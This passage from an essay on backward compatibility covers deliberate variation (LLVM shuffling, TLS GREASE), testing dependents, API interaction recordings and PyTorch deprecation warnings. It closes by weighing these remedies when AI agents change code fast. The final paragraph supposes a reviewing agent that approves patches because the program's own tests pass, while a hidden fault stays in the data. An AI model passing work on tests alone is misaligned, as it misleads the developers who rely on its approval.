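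Variation can make other work harder. Developers looking for the cause of a fault want the same input to give the same output every time. LLVM therefore lets them repeat some of the shuffles with a fixed seed, and its hash values vary only in builds with certain checks turned on. In other builds the values stay fixed, so outside programs can still come to depend on them. MaskRay notes that debuggers and profilers need some outputs to stay stable. One of the linker's shuffling options also had a bug that produced invalid files.

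Web browsers use the same idea to keep servers tolerant. At the start of an encrypted connection under the TLS protocol, the browser lists the options it supports, and the server is supposed to ignore any it doesn't recognize. Some servers refused the connection instead, but nobody noticed until browsers tried to introduce a new option. By then, the faulty servers were widely used. In 2016, Google's engineers introduced a technique called GREASE in Chrome. The browser adds meaningless options to its list, chosen at random from a reserved set, so a server that rejects unknown options fails the first time its developer tries it with Chrome.

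The main advantage of GREASE is that the developer makes the repair before the server has any users. For the same reason, variation is hard to introduce late. If Cloudflare had started shuffling its DNS records in 2026, it would have caused the failures it wanted to prevent. A maintainer also has to think of the property that needs varying, and a server could still tolerate GREASE by ignoring only the reserved values.

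### Testing and observing dependents

Running dependents' tests before a release, as CRAN does, finds breaks that nobody predicted. CRAN can do this only for packages in its own collection, and most R users write code that they never submit to it. The tests are also often weak. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 262 Java projects whose tests caught only 47 percent of the faults that researchers planted in direct dependencies and 35 percent of those in indirect ones.

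Monce and colleagues detect more changes with the same tests by recording everything that passes between a program and a library while the tests run. They then record again with the new version of the library and compare the two. In one of their examples, a Java library had returned a list that callers could add to. After a maintainer tidied the code, it returned a fixed-length list with the same contents. A test that checked the contents would pass, but any program that added an item would crash. The difference appears in the recordings because they include the type of list.

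They tried their tool on two libraries and 27 programs that use them, planting 158 faults one at a time. The programs' own tests caught 89 percent of the faults, and the recordings caught 96 percent. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for real changes, because the faults were crude: each replaced a whole function with one that returned nothing or zero. Most of the seven faults the recordings missed either affected something other than a returned value, such as a file, or made no difference to the program.

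A recording can't capture behaviour that the tests never trigger. Like a penalty on changed output, it also leaves out running time and what survives a crash, and it flags harmless changes, such as a different type of list that supports all the same operations.

### Warnings before the change

A maintainer who knows which behaviour will change can give dependents time to prepare. ezyang's *Silent BC Breaking Changes* (BC stands for backward compatibility) describes how to do this in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch can spread a calculation over several machines, each holding part of a sum. If one machine held 3 and another held 4, calling `item()` used to return 3 on the first and 4 on the second. The developers considered this a bug and wanted both to return 7, but some programs might have deliberately used the partial values, which take less work to get.

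If `item()` started returning 7, those programs would keep running with wrong numbers. ezyang recommends first making the call fail with a message naming two unambiguous replacements, one for the partial value and one for the total. After everyone has had time to choose, `item()` can come back with its new meaning. For a widely used function, a period of warnings should precede the errors, and a switch should let users postpone the change. Contreras's proposal to make overlapping memcpy copies crash for one release was a cruder version of this.

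Warnings work well when the library can recognize a risky call. ezyang worked on a change to `reshape()`, which rearranges data and returns either a copy or a view of the original. The difference matters only if the program later modifies one and then reads the other, so a warning at the call would mostly reach people who had nothing to fix. Cloudflare had even fewer options, because it could not use a DNS reply to warn a network switch that the switch would soon be unable to read such replies.

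### When agents make the changes

There is little direct evidence on how well these remedies would work with AI agents that change code much faster than people do. For a rough sense of the problem's size, suppose a program uses 50 libraries, each library makes 10 changes a year, and each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the program. The program will break about once every two years. If agents make 1,000 changes a year to each library, with the same risk per change, it will break about once a week.

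Remedies that depend on people acting in time would probably be weakened most, because a warning helps little if ten more changes arrive before anyone has read it. Package authors on CRAN already find a few weeks too short, and ezyang notes that some systems take more than a month just to pick up new code.

Complaint-based rules like Linux's might hold up better than expected. Developers find a faulty change by testing the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeating the test on the half that contains the fault. This takes about 10 tests for 1,000 changes and about 17 for 100,000. Reverting the faulty change is harder, because later changes may build on it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a simple revert can become impossible within days or weeks, once other software relies on the changes that followed.

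Automated remedies depend mostly on computing power. A maintainer could combine a week's changes, run all the dependents' tests once, and look for the responsible change only if a test fails. Deliberate variation scales even better, because a program that works with many different record orders will keep working however often the order changes. Letting old and new versions coexist, as npm does, also works however quickly changes arrive, but somebody has to keep fixing security holes in the old versions.

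Maintainers can also release changes less often than they write them. Agents could improve a library every hour while users receive a new version twice a year, with release candidates well in advance. Users would get each speed-up a few months later, which seems a minor drawback for most libraries. Urgent security fixes would need a faster release process.

Agents could also repair the dependents. The models in *Who Broke Me?* failed at such repairs mostly because they couldn't find which library function had changed. An agent that had just made the change would already have this information. It could search public code for programs at risk, run them, and send each project a patch with an explanation. In Coase's terms, this would greatly reduce the transaction costs of finding the people affected and reaching an agreement with them. Human developers have done similar work. One Eclipse developer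 wrote individual patches to move other projects to a new interface, and kernel developers do this routinely within their own code.

The agent couldn't patch Cisco's firmware or a private program it has never seen. For public projects, somebody has to review the patches, and several of Bogart and colleagues' interviewees already struggled with the number of notifications they got. If each of 50 libraries sent a repair once a year, the program in the example would get nearly one a week, and its developers would spend the time they had saved on repairs reviewing patches. They could let another agent approve the patches, but if that agent checks only the program's own tests, it will accept a repair that makes them pass while leaving an invisible character in the data.
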